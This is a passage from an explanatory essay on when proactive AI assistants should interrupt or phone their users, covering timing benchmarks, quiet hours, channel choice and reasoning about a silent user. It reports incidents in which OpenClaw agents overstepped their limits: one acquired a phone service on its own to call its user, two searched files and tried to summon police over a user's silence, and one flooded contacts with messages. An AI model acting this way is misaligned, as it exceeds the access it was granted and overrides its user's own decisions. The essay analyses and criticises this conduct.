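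ProAgentBench can't show whether an interruption would have been welcome. Opening a chatbot is good evidence that someone wants help, but they may want to ask for it in their own way. An unprompted offer also adds least at that moment, because the user is already asking.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of when to speak from what to say. Its benchmark, PITCH, contains 35 typed conversations in which two to four people discussed research or planned a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped. For each message, they marked the ideal turn to insert it after and the earliest and latest acceptable points, or said that it should not appear at all.

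The model is given one of these messages and reads the conversation one turn at a time, deciding after each turn whether to post it. Once posted, the message can't be withdrawn. In other versions of the test, the model can see five turns ahead or read the whole conversation before choosing. Wang and colleagues also gave the first version of the test to people who had not been in the conversations.

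| Who chose the moment | Matched at least one participant's ideal turn | Fell within at least one participant's acceptable window |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| AI models deciding live, on average | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outsiders deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| AI models that had read the whole conversation, on average | 57.8% | 92.7% |

The best live model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, above the outsiders' average. Most models therefore have room to improve, but the task is hard for anyone who doesn't know where a conversation is going. Seeing five turns ahead raised the models' average only to 22.4%.

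When live models mistimed a message, they nearly always posted it too soon. They posted 46.4% of messages before any participant's acceptable window had opened, and only 1.0% after every window had closed. Outsiders were early less often, at 39.7%. Wang and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning behind the decisions to post. It classified 92.8% of the justifications as claims that the message fitted the current conversation, and only 0.14% as explicit consideration of waiting.

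These models mostly assessed whether the message was relevant, when they should have compared interrupting now with interrupting later. An assistant told only to report anything that "needs attention" is likely to make the same mistake. One possible check is to require the assistant to name the next good moment to interrupt and explain why the message shouldn't wait until then. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much it would help.

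Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, test whether models can detect one kind of breakpoint, the end of a step in a physical task, so that an assistant can give the next instruction. They used recordings of people wearing a headset while they made coffee, assembled a badge or did similar jobs. Two of the researchers marked the end of each step by finding when the objects reached the right state, and they could look at later footage when unsure.

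The test used 1,179 steps to measure how much waiting time each method would save and how often it would move on when the step was not correctly finished. No method did well on both. With video, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 45.3% of the time that perfect timing would have saved, but it moved on wrongly in 47.9% of steps. When the same model used still images and chose when to check again, it saved 31.9% and moved on wrongly in 11.0%.

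Few methods beat a simple timer based on how long an expert took. With ten seconds added to the expert's time, the timer saved 23.6% and moved on wrongly in 18.7% of steps. The video version also had the highest accuracy, at 82.6%, when Andrist and colleagues scored each query separately. A developer who looked only at that figure would choose a system that gives the next instruction at the wrong time in nearly half of all steps. Requiring two or three positive answers in a row can reduce these mistakes, but it delays the assistant's response.

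### When people disagree about the right moment

A benchmark has to treat someone's judgement as correct, but people often disagree about timing. In PITCH, everyone in the group chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages. The gap between the earliest and latest choices was typically two turns, but for about one message in ten it was 19 or more.

Wang and colleagues also scored each participant against the rest of their group. On average, a participant's choice matched 40.6% of the other members' ideal turns and fell within 76.1% of their acceptable windows. An assistant that perfectly copied one participant would therefore score only about 41% for exact timing against the others, so a score well below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has poor judgement.

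The score also depends on how researchers combine participants' opinions. The models' live choices were acceptable to at least one participant 50.5% of the time. They were acceptable to everyone 24.2% of the time, counting only the 296 messages for which such a moment existed. For the other 88 messages, no moment suited the whole group, so any choice would have gone against someone's preference.

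Different problems can also produce the same average score. An assistant scores 50% if it always suits half its users and never suits the rest, or if it is right half the time for every user. A timing setting might solve the problem in the first case, but in the second the assistant needs better judgement. To tell these apart, researchers have to report results for each user and count early and late interruptions separately.

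In the SpotMe study, seven of the 16 participants wanted the assistant to be free to help directly, four wanted it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent unless they approached it. The other three said it depended on the situation, such as whether they were new to the material. In the smart-glasses study, some people welcomed price comparisons for expensive products but not for everyday goods.

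Some disagreement about timing arises because a message can suit more than one moment, not because people's tastes differ. One PITCH message suggesting snacks fitted both when the group first mentioned food and when they returned to the subject much later. People's own answers can also change. Yang and colleagues note that someone might not mark a moment as needing a reminder to get up and move, but find the reminder reasonable when they see it. An assistant should therefore learn from its user's responses over time, and not rely entirely on the preferences they gave at the start.

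### From the desk to a phone at home

None of these studies tested an assistant that phones people at home. Breakpoints probably matter there too, since people also lose their place in a recipe or a conversation. Models are also likely to speak too early or too often there, because they did so in both office work and group chat, but the exact rates are much less likely to apply.

Developers could dismiss a notice with a click, and it disturbed nobody else. A ringing phone can wake a child or stop a conversation, and the user may not know whether the call is important until they answer. Mark and colleagues found phone calls no more disruptive than instant messages, but they had told participants to respond to both immediately, so participants could not leave a message until later, which is its main advantage.

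Breakpoints at home are also harder to detect. An editing program can recognise a commit, but an assistant can't tell when someone has finished a bedtime story or an argument unless the household lets it listen or watch. A phone can detect a few useful signs, such as the end of a call or the user unlocking the screen. The user is then probably awake and has the phone to hand, but they may still be busy. For example, they may have unlocked it to call a doctor.

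The group-chat results are especially hard to apply to a phone call. Each PITCH message concerned the conversation already under way, so the model could use the topic to help decide when to speak. News of a cancelled flight usually has nothing to do with what the user is doing at home, so the assistant has to rely on how interruptible they seem and how long the news can wait. If the airline cancels the 15:00 flight at 09:10 while the user is on another call, the assistant can wait for that call to end. These studies can't show when it is right to wake someone, because all their participants were awake.

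## Acceptable hours and the choice of channel

In early 2026, Alex Finn, who runs the AI company Creator Buddy, posted that his OpenClaw agent, Henry, had phoned him unprompted early one morning and now "won't stop calling" him. According to NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*, Finn said that Henry had got a phone number overnight through Twilio, a company that lets software make calls, connected itself to ChatGPT's voice service, and waited for him to wake up before calling.

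Later accounts differ on whether the agent waited to call. In Hyperight's *OpenClaw’s Proactive AI Agents Are Messaging Humans and Organizing Themselves*, the call woke Finn and was meant as a morning briefing. In Prompted's *The AI That Called It’s Human*, the agent was stuck on a task, waited until Finn would be awake, and then called to ask for more control over his computer. In *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the call woke the user, who claimed the agent had waited until morning.

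Finn's own account later became milder. In *OpenClaw Explained* (2026), an episode of the podcast Moonshots recorded on 27 February, he said that Henry had called him "one time" and that he had since disabled the calls because they worked "kinda weird". When the hosts asked to speak to Henry, Finn typed a request for a call. Henry asked whether to ring, Finn said yes, and Henry then reported that its calling software no longer seemed to be running.

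Finn's post and a video of the agent talking to him by phone and opening YouTube on his computer are on record. There is only his word for what happened overnight, and none of these accounts gives the exact hour or includes the agent's log. The blog Expatriotic calls the episode "most likely staged". Finn also had a reason to want a good story, since he was among the creators promoting the software, according to Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*.

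The call was technically feasible, though. By 12 January the project's code repository included an official plugin for calls through Twilio, and the *Scientific American* reporter's agent rang him when he asked it to. The Startup Ideas Podcast's *Clawdbot Clearly Explained (and how to use it)* (2026) describes Finn setting expectations for proactive behaviour and having Henry do research while he slept. If the agent did ring unprompted, it may have been following that general instruction.

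If the call woke Finn, Henry called at the wrong hour. If Henry waited until Finn was awake, the hour was right but the choice to call was doubtful, because Finn mostly talked to his agent on Telegram and a message there would have been enough.

### What people expect of a call at night

Most people save night-time calls for emergencies, so someone whose phone rings at three in the morning expects bad news and is frightened before they pick up, even if the call is only about a cheap television.

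In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such expectations. On their theory, which some of them first set out in 2024 with generative AI in mind, people rarely calculate what to do. Instead they complete a familiar pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The answer varies with the situation, the person's role and the culture. Loud talk, for example, is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema. The theory would also explain why a sister can ring at eleven at night but a dentist's receptionist can't.

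AI assistants don't yet have a settled role. Finn describes Henry as his chief of staff and models his agents on a company, so a call at seven in the morning might fit his idea of the job. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a kitchen appliance would find the same call bizarre. Since there is no standard hour for developers to look up, they have good reason to ask each user.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state precisely, from implicit ones, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words. A rule against calling after ten is explicit, while the sense that a friend sounds tired and would like to hang up is implicit. Quiet hours, when the assistant may not contact someone except under stated exceptions, turn part of an implicit norm into an explicit one. Much of the implicit norm is lost, since quiet hours don't cover bad moments at other times,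 such as the middle of the afternoon.

In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) separate the scene, which anyone could observe, from the context, which is what the situation means to the person in it. An explicit rule leaves out the context. A dim living room at 21:30 means a free evening for one user, while for another it means that the baby has finally gone to sleep. They conclude that an agent should judge when to wait and vary how strongly it intervenes, instead of choosing only between acting and doing nothing. Their model is conceptual and they haven't tested it, but it gives a reason to choose the hour and the channel together.

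A theory of what people consider appropriate can't settle what an assistant ought to do. Leibo and colleagues regard norms as largely arbitrary and quick to change, so if millions of assistants began calling people at midnight, people might come to see the calls as normal even though they would still lose sleep.

### What waking someone costs

Some of the best evidence on this comes from people who work on call. In *Disturbed Sleep While Being On-Call* (1988), Torsvall and Åkerstedt recorded the brain activity of a small group of ships' engineers. On nights when an alarm might summon them, the engineers slept less, had less deep sleep, and were sleepier the next day. Some of the disturbance appeared before any alarm had sounded, which Torsvall and Åkerstedt attributed to apprehension.

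If that applies to phones, an assistant that might ring at any hour can harm its user's sleep even on nights when it stays silent, so a reliable promise not to call would have some value in itself. The comparison is loose, because an engineer has to get up and fix a ship, while most people can ignore a buzzing phone. Evidence on single notifications is weaker, because much of the research on phones and sleep is correlational and can't easily separate the effect of incoming messages from that of scrolling in bed.

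Waking someone can also make their answer worse, because people are often groggy and slow for up to half an hour after an abrupt awakening. An assistant that has to ring its user at 02:40 about replacement flights should therefore narrow the choice beforehand instead of asking them to compare three.

### Norms that nobody states

Leibo and colleagues model the human mind as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture. This suggests that real language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about manners, might behave well without instructions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each one, a model had an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road, and could achieve it politely or rudely. The instructions didn't mention the relevant norm, but the scene contained evidence of it, such as a marked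 crossing.

Without any hint about the norm, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. A broad hint, such as a reminder to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

The models followed the norm against interrupting more often than any other. In this scenario, a lost character had to ask for directions, and some of the people nearby were deep in conversation while another was free. With no hint, the models left the conversation alone in 68.7% of trials. Stating the rule raised this to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they both followed the norm and completed the task fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. An assistant strictly told not to disturb its user might similarly fail to leave even a silent note.

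Zhao and colleagues also compared different kinds of help for Gemini 3 Pro. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts of the scene, without stating any rule, raised it to 67.1%. The equivalent for a proactive assistant would be to include the user's local time, next alarm and last activity in every heartbeat, which may work better than a page of etiquette rules. That is a guess, since none of the eleven tasks involved a phone or the time of day. The scenes were also short and artificial, and newer models may do better.

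### Two legal defaults

American law sets acceptable hours for callers who know little about the people they call. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids debt collectors from contacting a consumer at a time they know, or should know, is inconvenient. Unless they know otherwise, they must assume convenient hours are 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. at the consumer's location. The Federal Communications Commission's rule on telephone solicitation sets the same hours for sales calls to homes.

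Neither rule applies when an assistant calls its own user, because the assistant isn't collecting a debt or making an uninvited sales call, but both are useful models for a default. Both use the local time of the person being called. The solicitation rule fixes the hours, while the debt-collection rule only presumes that certain hours are acceptable. A collector who knows that someone works nights can't rely on the standard hours, and a consumer can agree to a call at another time.

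The presumption is the better model for an assistant, which usually knows far more than a debt collector. An assistant that can read a calendar full of night shifts should know when its user sleeps, and should not interrupt them just because it is after eight in the morning. But the more an assistant knows, the more it infers, and it may infer wrongly. A user who replied to a message at 01:00 last night may have been awake because they were ill, not because their sleeping hours have changed. It seems safest to let the assistant narrow the permitted hours based on inference alone, but widen them only when the user agrees.

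The legal hours also mark the limit of what society tolerates from unwelcome callers. Plenty of people would hate a call at 8 a.m. on a Sunday, though it is legal, but someone may be happy to hear from their own assistant at 9:30 p.m. For a ringing phone, 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. is a reasonable default if the user can easily change it. A silent note needs no such limit.

### Quiet hours in software

OpenClaw's closest equivalent to quiet hours is an optional "active hours" setting, which makes the harness check the clock. An early version of the documentation relied partly on a prompt instead. The prompt, quoted in OpenClaw (2025), told the agent to check on "your human during day time", so the model had to work out whether it was day. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, entering the same start and end time for active hours, which a user might do to mean all day, stops the scheduled heartbeat altogether.

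The setting is too strict because it stops the assistant from doing silent work at night, such as looking up alternatives to a cancelled flight. It also doesn't cover immediate events such as the end of a background job, so the result of a long task started after dinner can arrive at 03:00. A better design would let the assistant work at any hour but hold its messages until acceptable hours.

In later versions, heartbeats are ordinary scheduled jobs. A new installation gets one called "Proactive check", which reports to the owner by direct message. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, active hours are now an optional setting for each job, so a security check can run all night while a shopping reminder waits. However, a single job without active hours can still wake a user who has set them for every other job.

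Focus modes on iPhones and Do Not Disturb on Android add another layer of protection by silencing calls and notifications, with exceptions for chosen people and apps. Because the phone applies these settings, they work even if the assistant has misjudged the hour. However, both systems can let through a second call from the same number within a few minutes, on the assumption that a person who redials has a good reason. Software can redial for no reason, so an assistant shouldn't use that exception unless its user has approved it.

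### Whether the assistant knows what time it is

A language model has no internal clock, so it can get the time only from the harness or by checking with a tool. Without timestamps on both messages, it can treat "back in five minutes" as equally recent whether the next message arrives four minutes or nine hours later.

*Your LLM Agents Are Temporally Blind* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell when enough time had passed that they should recheck earlier information. Without timestamps, most did only slightly better than chance, and adding timestamps helped only modestly. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a model shown the time won't necessarily use it.

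Ordinary code can easily compare two times, so there is little reason to leave quiet hours to the model. The code should check the time just before sending a message, because an OpenClaw heartbeat can run for up to ten minutes by default. One that starts at 21:59 could produce an alert at 22:09, after a 22:00 cutoff.

The code can still use the wrong time zone. If an OpenClaw user hasn't set one, active hours and scheduled jobs both follow the clock of the machine that runs the agent, according to OpenClaw's scheduling documentation. Hermes lets each job keep its own time zone, but Nous Research's *Cron Internals* warns that every part of the program that calculates the next run has to use it. If one part doesn't, the job may run several times in a burst or miss a scheduled run.

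### Four users who don't fit the default

A nurse who finishes a night shift at 07:30 might sleep from 09:00 to 16:00. A contact window of 08:00 to 21:00 would allow calls throughout that sleep. Reversing the window would allow calls at 03:00, when the nurse is looking after patients, and would also fail if next week's shifts were in the daytime. Quiet hours for this user have to follow the rota, and the assistant needs a separate rule for contact at work.

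A traveller has the opposite problem, since their habits stay the same while the local time changes. Suppose the assistant runs on a computer in New York with active hours of 09:00 to 22:00, and its user flies to Tokyo in January. The permitted hours now run from 23:00 to noon in Tokyo, so the assistant can call during the night but not in the afternoon. Setting the hours by the phone's location fixes this, if the user is willing to share it. If the location is uncertain, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance on debt collection suggests calling only when the hour is convenient everywhere the person might be, which is a cautious rule. With the legal hours, New York and Tokyo overlap for just three hours a day, from 08:00 to 11:00 in Tokyo, which is tolerable for optional calls but far too narrow for urgent ones.

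An on-call engineer wants the phone to ring at 03:00 if the company's servers fail. The exception should cover only server failures, not an expiring discount, and should end when the engineer's week on call does. The list of exceptions should be short because, as with the ships' engineers, even the possibility of an alarm may disrupt sleep.

Quiet hours need an exception for real emergencies, such as a smoke alarm going off. A general exception for "emergencies" leaves the model to decide what counts, and it may interpret the word too broadly. US restrictions on automated calls use a narrower definition. They exempt calls made for emergency purposes, which the Federal Communications Commission defines as situations affecting consumers' health and safety. This would cover a gas leak but not a cancelled flight. A user who wants to hear about cancelled flights at night can add them as a named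 exception, with a condition such as a departure before 09:00.

### A ladder of channels

If the permitted hours and their exceptions allow contact, the assistant has to choose a channel. Channels differ greatly in how much they disturb someone who is asleep or busy.

| Channel | Likely effect on a sleeping user | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Note in a log or morning briefing | None | News that can wait until the user looks |
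| Silent notification | Usually none | News the user should see on next picking up the phone |
| Message with sound or vibration | May wake them | News that matters within the hour, in waking hours |
| Ringing phone | Meant to wake them, unless a focus mode silences it | News that needs action before they would otherwise see it |
| Call that overrides the focus mode | Very likely to wake them | Danger, or an event the user has named in advance |

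The assistant should use the quietest channel that will reach the user in time for the news to be useful. For the 15:00 flight, a silent notification at 02:40 is enough because the user will be up at 07:00. For the 06:30 flight, ringing the phone is justified only if waking the user 80 minutes before the alarm would save the trip, as in the earlier calculation. Otherwise, the assistant can send a message with sound at 04:00, when the alarm goes off anyway.

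This ordering applies to a typical user with a phone by the bed, and circumstances can change it. 0x4d44, in *Hello, this is Claude*, describes a developer's plan to have coding agents phone when they get stuck. The developer spends hours walking in the hills, often in rain that makes a touchscreen hard to use, so a call is easier to deal with than a text. The phone's position can give some clues about the user's situation. krausefx, in *openclaw my automation setup*, looked into giving OpenClaw data on whether a phone is on a table, in a pocket or in the hand of someone walking. If the phone is on a table at 02:40, its owner could be asleep or still up.

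Even a quiet channel becomes disruptive if the assistant uses it often enough. Two OpenClaw agents sent a sleeping user more than 60 messages in one night, according to NDTV's *I Love You* (2026). Rules that rank channels by how disruptive they are therefore also have to limit the number of messages.

Whether the user recognizes the number also matters. In Hyperight's version of the Henry story, the call came from a number Finn didn't know. On the podcast where Finn later tried to demonstrate it, a host had just described a scam call claiming to come from Twitter's headquarters and told listeners to distrust any call that seems unusual. By that advice, Finn should have hung up on Henry. An assistant that may need to call should give its user the number beforehand, so that they can save it as a contact and decide whether to let it through their focus mode.

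## Urgency and the user who does not answer

On 2 October 2026, someone who posts on X as Grok's Therapist reported that two OpenClaw agents had spent most of a night trying to find out whether their user was safe. The user, a self-described AI researcher and ethicist, had been ill for several days and had gone to bed without telling them. At about 11 p.m., one agent asked the other, which ran on the same laptop, whether it had heard anything. According to the post, which NDTV reproduces, the agents sent the user more than 60 messages over the next six hours, searched the laptop's files for contact details, found the user's home address and looked for ways to reach the emergency services.

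Heute's *KI-Agenten sorgten sich um schlafenden User* reports that a user mentioned being ill to their AI agents only to explain that they would be less active. After five hours of silence, the agents asked for a single word, or an emoji if the user was asleep. They looked for the sheriff's office's phone number but couldn't call it, and they couldn't fill in the emergency services' contact forms. Heute's *KI-Agenten machen sich um einen kranken User Sorgen* reports that when the user woke up, one agent concluded that there had been no crisis, only a cold. The user has since enabled the agents to make calls.

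This account comes from the user, who posted screenshots. The press coverage adds no logs, independent witness or copy of the agents' instructions. One of the last messages was "I'M SCARED. I LOVE YOU". This doesn't show that the agent was afraid, because a language model can write in a frightened voice whether or not it feels fear. If the account is accurate, the agents acted as if the user's silence at bedtime meant danger.

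### What makes something urgent

A matter is urgent if waiting until the next good moment would do serious harm that contact now could prevent. A tax bill due in three months is important but not urgent, because telling the user in the morning instead of at midnight does no harm. With the cancelled flight, the assistant has an email and a departure time, so it can work out how much harm each hour of delay would do. But when a user doesn't answer, the assistant first has to infer whether anything has happened.

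OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* instructs new agents by default to stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 "unless urgent". An agent that has inferred from silence that its user may be dying will surely count that as urgent, so the mistake that prompts the message also exempts it from quiet hours. Nobody has reported whether the two agents had these instructions. A safer rule would let the assistant break quiet hours only for something it has observed, such as a message from the user about chest pain, and never for silence alone.

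### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an emergency once the user has failed to answer. Let e be the probability of an emergency before the assistant takes the silence into account, and let s be the probability that a safe user would be silent at that hour. If a user in an emergency never answers, then

P(emergency, given silence) = e / (e + (1 − e) × s)

Suppose e, the probability of an emergency at any one check, is 0.1%. This illustrative figure is probably too high for a healthy adult, since with one check a day it would mean an emergency about every three years. At bedtime, a safe user might be silent 90% of the time. If the user doesn't answer, the probability of an emergency is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.9), or about 0.11%, barely higher than before the check. In 1,000 such nights, there would be one emergency and about 899 nights when a safe user didn't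 answer.

In the afternoon, the same user might leave only 2% of messages unanswered when safe. The probability that a user who hasn't answered is unsafe then becomes 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02), or about 4.8%, which is enough to justify another message and perhaps a call.

| Situation (all figures illustrative) | Emergency, before the silence | Silence from a safe user | Emergency, given the silence |
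|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy user at bedtime | 0.1% | 90% | 0.11% |
| Healthy user in the afternoon | 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Sick user at bedtime | 1% | 98% | 1.0% |
| Sick user in the afternoon | 1% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Frail user who nearly always answers at 09:00 | 1% | 2% | 34% |

Illness makes an emergency more likely, but it also makes the user more likely to be napping. On these figures, a sick user who goes quiet in the afternoon is therefore slightly less worrying than a healthy one. The agents apparently treated the illness only as a sign of danger.

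Sending more messages doesn't help much either, because someone who sleeps through the first will probably sleep through the sixtieth for the same reason. Suppose a safe user would leave a single message unanswered 90% of the time. An agent that treated 60 unanswered messages as independent evidence would raise its estimate that the user is not safe from 0.1% to about 36%, when the correct figure stays near 0.11% all night. Asking a sleeping user for an emoji has the same flaw, since only someone awake could send one. The user's failure to answer the second agent also added no evidence, because both agents were waiting for the same sleeping person.

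The assistant would learn far more from one unanswered message at ten the next morning, if the user normally replies by nine. It can estimate s from its records by counting how often this user has answered at each time of day. Estimating e is harder because most users will never have had an emergency while the assistant was running. The assistant would have to use a figure from people of similar age and health.

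Even a direct alarm is often false. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 216 people in the Czech Republic whose devices raised 4,409 SOS alarms. Only 16.6% of the alarms required the monitoring centre to intervene, and 55.3% were accidental. Most of the 4,409 alarms came from someone pressing a button, which is much stronger evidence of trouble than a missing reply.

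### "The user would want this"

Someone might defend the agents with a short argument:

1. The user may be in danger.
2. A user in danger would want the assistant to get help.
3. So this user would want the assistant to get help.
4. An assistant may do whatever its user would want.
5. So this assistant may get help.

Any user may be in danger on any night, so that possibility can't justify acting without an estimate of how likely it is. It is also a mistake to infer what this user would want from what people in danger would want, because this user is probably asleep. The assistant should instead consider what the user would want it to do on every night that looks like this one, when about 900 are harmless for each emergency. Few people would want their files searched and the sheriff called on all those nights. Someone with epilepsy who lives alone might well want some version of this, and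 the assistant can find out by asking beforehand.

"Get help" also covers very different actions. A user might welcome a text to their sister but dread a visit from the police, perhaps because of a bad experience with them. An assistant that guesses what its user wants also has to guess how the user would want it done.

The hardest claim to accept is that an assistant may do whatever its user would want. If a man's neighbour takes his car without asking, he has a complaint even if he would gladly have lent it, because the decision was his to make. An assistant could also use the claim to authorise itself, since it can describe almost anything it is inclined to do as something the user would want.

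A good counterargument is that doctors treat unconscious patients without their consent, and hardly anyone objects. But those doctors can't ask the patient, can't safely wait, and provide treatment that nearly everyone would accept. Under those conditions, acting on a presumed wish seems right. The two agents couldn't get an answer either, but they could almost certainly have waited until morning, and many people wouldn't want a visit from the sheriff over a cold.

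### Acting for someone without a mandate

Civil law has rules for this situation that derive from Roman law. The German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation*, sections 677 to 687, applies when someone handles another person's affairs without instructions. A typical case is a neighbour who finds water pouring out of a flat whose owner is on holiday.

Section 677 requires the neighbour to act as the owner's interests demand, taking into account the owner's actual or presumed wishes. Under section 681, the neighbour must also notify the owner as soon as feasible and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. So the neighbour can shut off the water at once but must consult the owner before choosing a new floor.

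If the neighbour should have realised that the owner wouldn't want the intervention, section 678 of the Code makes the neighbour pay for any resulting damage, even if they were otherwise careful. But under section 680, someone who intervenes to ward off danger is responsible only for deliberate harm and gross negligence.

By these standards, the agents' first message was reasonable because it notified the user and asked for a decision. They should then have waited unless waiting was dangerous. At a probability of around 1%, even allowing for the illness, they had little reason to think it was, so looking for a way to summon the sheriff was premature.

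The user's reaction complicates this verdict. Section 684 allows a person to ratify an intervention afterwards, and this user, who responded by giving the agents a phone, presumably approved of what they were trying to do. But the user gave that approval after a night in which no officer had knocked on the door, and it can't retroactively justify the agents' reasoning.

The doctrine is only an analogy. It applies to people who have no instructions, while an assistant usually has some, and an AI agent can't pay damages. Leniency towards rescuers makes sense for humans, who might otherwise walk past a burst pipe for fear of being sued. It seems less necessary for language models, since those in the timing benchmarks usually spoke too early. The duties to notify and wait apply much better to assistants, because they protect the user whether or not anyone can sue.

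### Mistaken concern and simple loops

An assistant may flood people with messages for reasons other than a mistaken belief about the user. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January 2026 to send him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. He told Bloomberg that after he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts (*OpenClaw User Says AI Went Rogue, Highlighting Risks of Agents*). Boyd changed the program's code to reduce the risks. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was "simply not done yet".

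Bloomberg gives no cause, and nothing in Boyd's account suggests that the agent was responding to signs that anyone was in danger. A loop is a more likely explanation. For example, a program that mistakes its own outgoing messages for new incoming ones will keep replying to itself. OpenClaw's *iMessage* describes a later safeguard that records each incoming message so that the agent doesn't handle it twice, but there is no evidence that repeated handling caused Boyd's problem.

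In a smaller case, a user who had moved from WhatsApp to Discord told Boxmining's readers that the agent tried to revive the old WhatsApp connection overnight. Each message from the user's girlfriend then triggered an automatic pairing request, and she woke up to a series of them.

One way to tell the two kinds of message flood apart is to ask whether a reply would have ended it. The October agents had asked for one word, so a reply at midnight would probably have stopped them. In a loop, a reply changes nothing or triggers another message. Loops require a software fix, while mistaken concern requires better reasoning about a user's silence and stricter rules on what agents may do in response to it.

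Both may have been present in the October case. Each agent could treat the other's alarm as new information, and a heartbeat that runs in the main conversation includes the model's own earlier messages in its context. A model that has just written twenty anxious messages is likely to write another. This is a plausible explanation for the escalating tone, but confirming it would require the logs.

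### Limits on trying again

Escalation means moving to a more intrusive channel, or contacting another person, when the user doesn't answer. Each step does more harm if the user is only asleep, so each should require a higher probability that something is wrong. For example, a user's failure to answer at bedtime justifies only a silent message.

The simplest check is a cap on attempts, which ordinary code should enforce. OpenClaw's template includes an instruction to stay quiet if the last check was less than 30 minutes ago. At that rate, two agents would send about 24 messages in six hours, so if the October agents had this instruction, they didn't follow it. The cap should also apply to each recipient rather than each agent, or a user with five agents will get five times as many messages. Developers can't rely on software to catch repeats by default. When OpenClaw turned heartbeats into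 ordinary scheduled jobs, it removed their duplicate filter, so the same update can now reach the user more than once.

The assistant should wait longer after each attempt to reach the user. A second message soon after the first is useful because the user may have missed the first one while in the shower. Later messages are less useful, since whatever is keeping the user from answering will probably last a while. If the first gap is 15 minutes and each later gap is twice as long as the one before, the assistant sends five messages in six hours instead of 60. At night, it should send one silent message and try again after the user's usual waking time.

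If the user still doesn't answer when they normally would, the assistant needs someone else to contact. The user should have chosen this person in advance, with the person's agreement, and decided when the assistant may contact them and what it may tell them. The October agents searched the laptop's files for a contact, and might as easily have found an estranged parent or a former landlord. A contact the user has chosen can often resolve the matter without anyone visiting, as when a sister knows that the user went to bed early.

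Monitoring systems for older people already work roughly this way. *PATROL* describes one that alerts the person first and turns to carers only if there is no reply. The system raises an alert five minutes after the usual time for something critical, such as medication, and after 30 minutes for other activities. Some fall detectors still produce as many as five false alarms an hour, which can annoy carers and may lead them to ignore a real emergency.

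An assistant should not request a welfare check, in which police or paramedics visit the home, just because the user has not answered, unless the user agreed to this beforehand. The user should decide how long the silence must last, at what times of day it counts, and whom the assistant must try first. The October user has given the agents the means to call but, as far as anyone has reported, has not set any such conditions. If the agents reason the same way the next time the user goes to bed early, they may well get through to the sheriff.

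### When the user really is in danger

These limits could stop the assistant from calling in a real emergency. A life matters far more than a night's sleep, so a 0.11% probability of an emergency isn't enough by itself to rule out a call. By the threshold calculated earlier, the assistant should call at that probability if the benefit in a real emergency is at least about 900 times the harm of a false alarm, and the benefit of saving a life could easily be that large.

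But the benefit depends on how much better an ambulance is than the next best option, such as calling the chosen contact, and an ambulance won't change the outcome of every emergency. The rule would also apply to every user. If the assistant had 10 million users and 90% of them were silent at bedtime, it would make about nine million emergency calls a night. Dispatchers couldn't find the real emergencies among them, so people who had phoned for help themselves would have to wait.

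Excessive caution is most clearly dangerous for people who can't ask for help. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* followed people over 90. In 141 falls, the person was alone, couldn't get up, and had some form of call alarm. They didn't use the alarm in 113 of these falls (80%), and they lay on the floor for more than an hour in 38 of the 141. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation* lists reasons people don't use such alarms, including that they can't press the button, forget to wear it, or can't let helpers in. An assistant that waits for a request would not help many of these people.

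A rule that requires consent at the time can also fail users who can't answer. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that required a prototype care robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless that person didn't assent. Since an unconscious person can't assent, the robot would never have called for the people who needed it most. Under the revised rule, the robot asks "Are you okay?" and holds back only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent. Calinescu and colleagues also shortened the period after a refusal when the robot may not call to one minute, because a smoke alarm might go off during a longer ban, and someone who declines help after a fall hasn't declined it for a fire.

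They found these flaws by checking the logic of the rules, so the work doesn't show how well a robot would recognise an unconscious person. But it explains why silence can justify a call in the robot's case and not in the October agents' case. The robot has already seen someone on the floor when it asks its question, whereas the agents had seen nothing unusual.

The assistant should therefore need prior consent only when the user's silence is the only sign of trouble. If a user types that their chest hurts and they can't breathe, then stops answering, the assistant has direct evidence of danger and no time to wait. Nearly anyone would want it to call an ambulance in that situation, and the German rules also favour doing so.

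For a frail user who lives alone, a plan agreed in advance can make silence a good reason to act. Suppose this user nearly always answers a greeting at 09:00, as in the last row of the table, where silence implies a 34% chance of an emergency. If the user didn't answer the greeting, the assistant could ring them at 09:15. If they didn't pick up, it could ring a neighbour with a key at 09:20, and if the neighbour didn't pick up, it could request a welfare check at 09:30.

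## What the user has authorised

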